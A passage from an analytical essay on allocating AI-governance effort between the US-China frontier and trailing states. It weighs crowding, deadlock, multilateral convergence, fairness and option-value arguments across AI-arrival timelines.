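| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

If "early" means before 2033, early cases have 40% of the weight before the adjustment and 68% after it. Using those figures in the example instead of the arrival probabilities lowers the trailing states' share from 17% to 13%. The share changes little despite the large shift in dates because late cases still count for more once maturity is included. Levin says his multipliers, which come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, may be completely wrong.

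### Crowding

The main reason to prioritise work for early AI arrival is that later arrival leaves more time for other people to help. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared technical safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work the problem will ever receive.

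He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that late arrival would eventually receive ten times as much work. By these estimates, an extra unit of work aimed at early arrival was worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much as one aimed at late arrival.

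But present work can also attract more people later. When Cotton-Barratt assumed that any added work would grow at the same rate as the rest of the field, work aimed at late arrival came out about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. He thought the truth was between the two models, and that estimates varied enough for two people to reach opposite conclusions.

If other people eventually do five times as much work on the late cases in the allocation example as on the early ones, the late cases' weight falls to a fifth and the trailing states' share falls from 14% to 8%. Levin's multipliers already include some crowding, so applying both adjustments would count that crowding twice.

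The value of extra effort also depends on how much each group of states already receives. Suppose that 95% of present effort goes to frontier states and the best share is 86%. An extra unit would then do about three times as much good in a trailing state as in a frontier state (0.14/0.05 against 0.86/0.95), and a small funder should spend its whole budget on trailing states until the balance changes. If trailing states already received 25% of the effort, an extra unit would do about half as much good there as in a frontier state.

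It isn't clear which case is closer to reality. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that it is hard to know everything the field is working on. The answer also depends on whether government spending counts. Chatham House reports that the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and that Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute. A grant of a few million would add little to those sums, but much of the European money will pay for ordinary regulation rather than work on transformative AI. A foundation could probably add more by funding neglected topics in Brussels, or by working in trailing states whose governments spend almost nothing.

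### Deadlock between the two powers

Effort may also achieve little in frontier states. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training. If these obstacles halve what effort achieves in both countries, trailing states' share of effort in the example rises from 14% to 25%. The split would be equal only if effort in frontier states achieved about a sixth as much as effort elsewhere.

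A reduction that large seems unlikely. The deadlock concerns international agreements, and people can still work on domestic law, company policies and technical standards in both countries. Chatham House also says that the European Union is retreating from safety towards competitiveness, that middle powers are less willing to adopt strict rules because they fear losing access to AI, and that international institutions can't enforce anything. These problems lower the return on effort in trailing states too, and the division of effort depends only on the ratio between the returns in frontier and trailing states.

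Chatham House thinks lasting international governance may come only after a crisis. If so, today's talks are a poor measure of what work on US-China agreements could achieve, because a draft that neither government will discuss now could become useful within days of a crisis. Drafts prepared in trailing states could become useful too, as long as somebody in Washington or Beijing would accept them.

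### The case against thinking only about two powers

Other critics reject the two-power picture. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, published by Cambridge's Bennett School, Turobov (2026) writes that "the binary is the problem". His team analysed 1,041 policy documents from a decade of work by international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN. They found the organisations converging on similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, although they had expected to find competing blocs.

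The organisations pursue these aims differently. On transparency, for instance, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turobov argues that countries can cooperate without identical rules if each set of rules provides equivalent protection. He thinks such cooperation can survive diplomatic quarrels because it arises from shared problems. He also thinks the states that host the discussions gain influence, because they choose the agenda and today's frameworks become the starting point for later ones.

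Turobov's documents are good evidence that many governments want similar things from AI policy, but much weaker evidence that those governments could influence how an American or Chinese company trains its most powerful model. His argument applies mainly to scenarios in which advanced AI arrives late. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019, and by his account they had become a baseline for the G20 and for national strategies by 2024. At that pace, a similar effort that began in 2027 would mature around 2032, too late for most early-arrival scenarios but in time for late ones.

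Görgen, who advises Brazil's industry ministry, is more concerned with who will bear the harm, since job losses will be worldwide. He argues that if only the United States and its allies create the new institutions, those institutions will manage the transition for their members and leave everyone else with the consequences. He notes that within five weeks this summer the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed a system for governing AI. In July China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization.

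This speed gives trailing states a reason to act early even if transformative AI arrives soon. A state that can't build a frontier model may still negotiate the terms on which it uses one, and it has more bargaining power while the two powers are still looking for partners. The 28 countries that joined China's organisation may also gain some influence over Beijing, which the formula leaves out because it counts the two groups separately. It's unclear how much they will gain, since the organisation is only a few months old.

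Görgen's main complaint is about fairness, and it would stand even if trailing states had no chance of changing the outcome. Legitimacy, legal power over foreign companies and control of parts of the chip supply chain are also reasons to work outside the two frontier states. These reasons don't depend on whether trailing states catch up, so they could justify giving those states a larger share of effort than the formula does.

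### Work that pays off only if timelines are long

Much of the work in trailing states could wait. If transformative AI arrives early, work done there now will have been largely wasted, and if it doesn't, there will be time to do it later. But delay harms projects that take many years.

Suppose a project costs c and would be worth B after a late arrival but nothing after an early one. A funder can start now or wait until it is clear that AI hasn't arrived early, by which time only a share ρ of the benefit remains. With a 40% chance of late arrival, starting now is worth 0.4B − c and waiting is worth 0.4(ρB − c). Starting now is better if

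(1 − ρ)B / c > 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

The benefit lost by waiting must therefore be more than 1.5 times the cost. If early arrival is 90% likely, the benefit must be more than nine times the cost. A six-month legal analysis would rarely meet either threshold, because a team could do it later and lose almost nothing. Training a generation of officials might meet the first threshold but not the second.

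Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk undervalue projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or building a movement. He gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book that takes that long to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. On shorter timelines, with only a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2032, a six-year project keeps about 40% of its value. Even then, a slow project can be worth choosing if it is several times better than the alternatives, and Ord notes that a person's best option often is. In an August interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he also said he wanted governments to hedge against early AI while building treaties and institutions that may need many years.

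Small first steps can pass the test even when a full programme can't. A foundation could fund a few fellowships for officials in India or Brazil, or regular meetings between Chinese and foreign safety researchers, and expand them if 2030 passes without transformative AI. The people and contacts, which money can't buy quickly, would already be in place.
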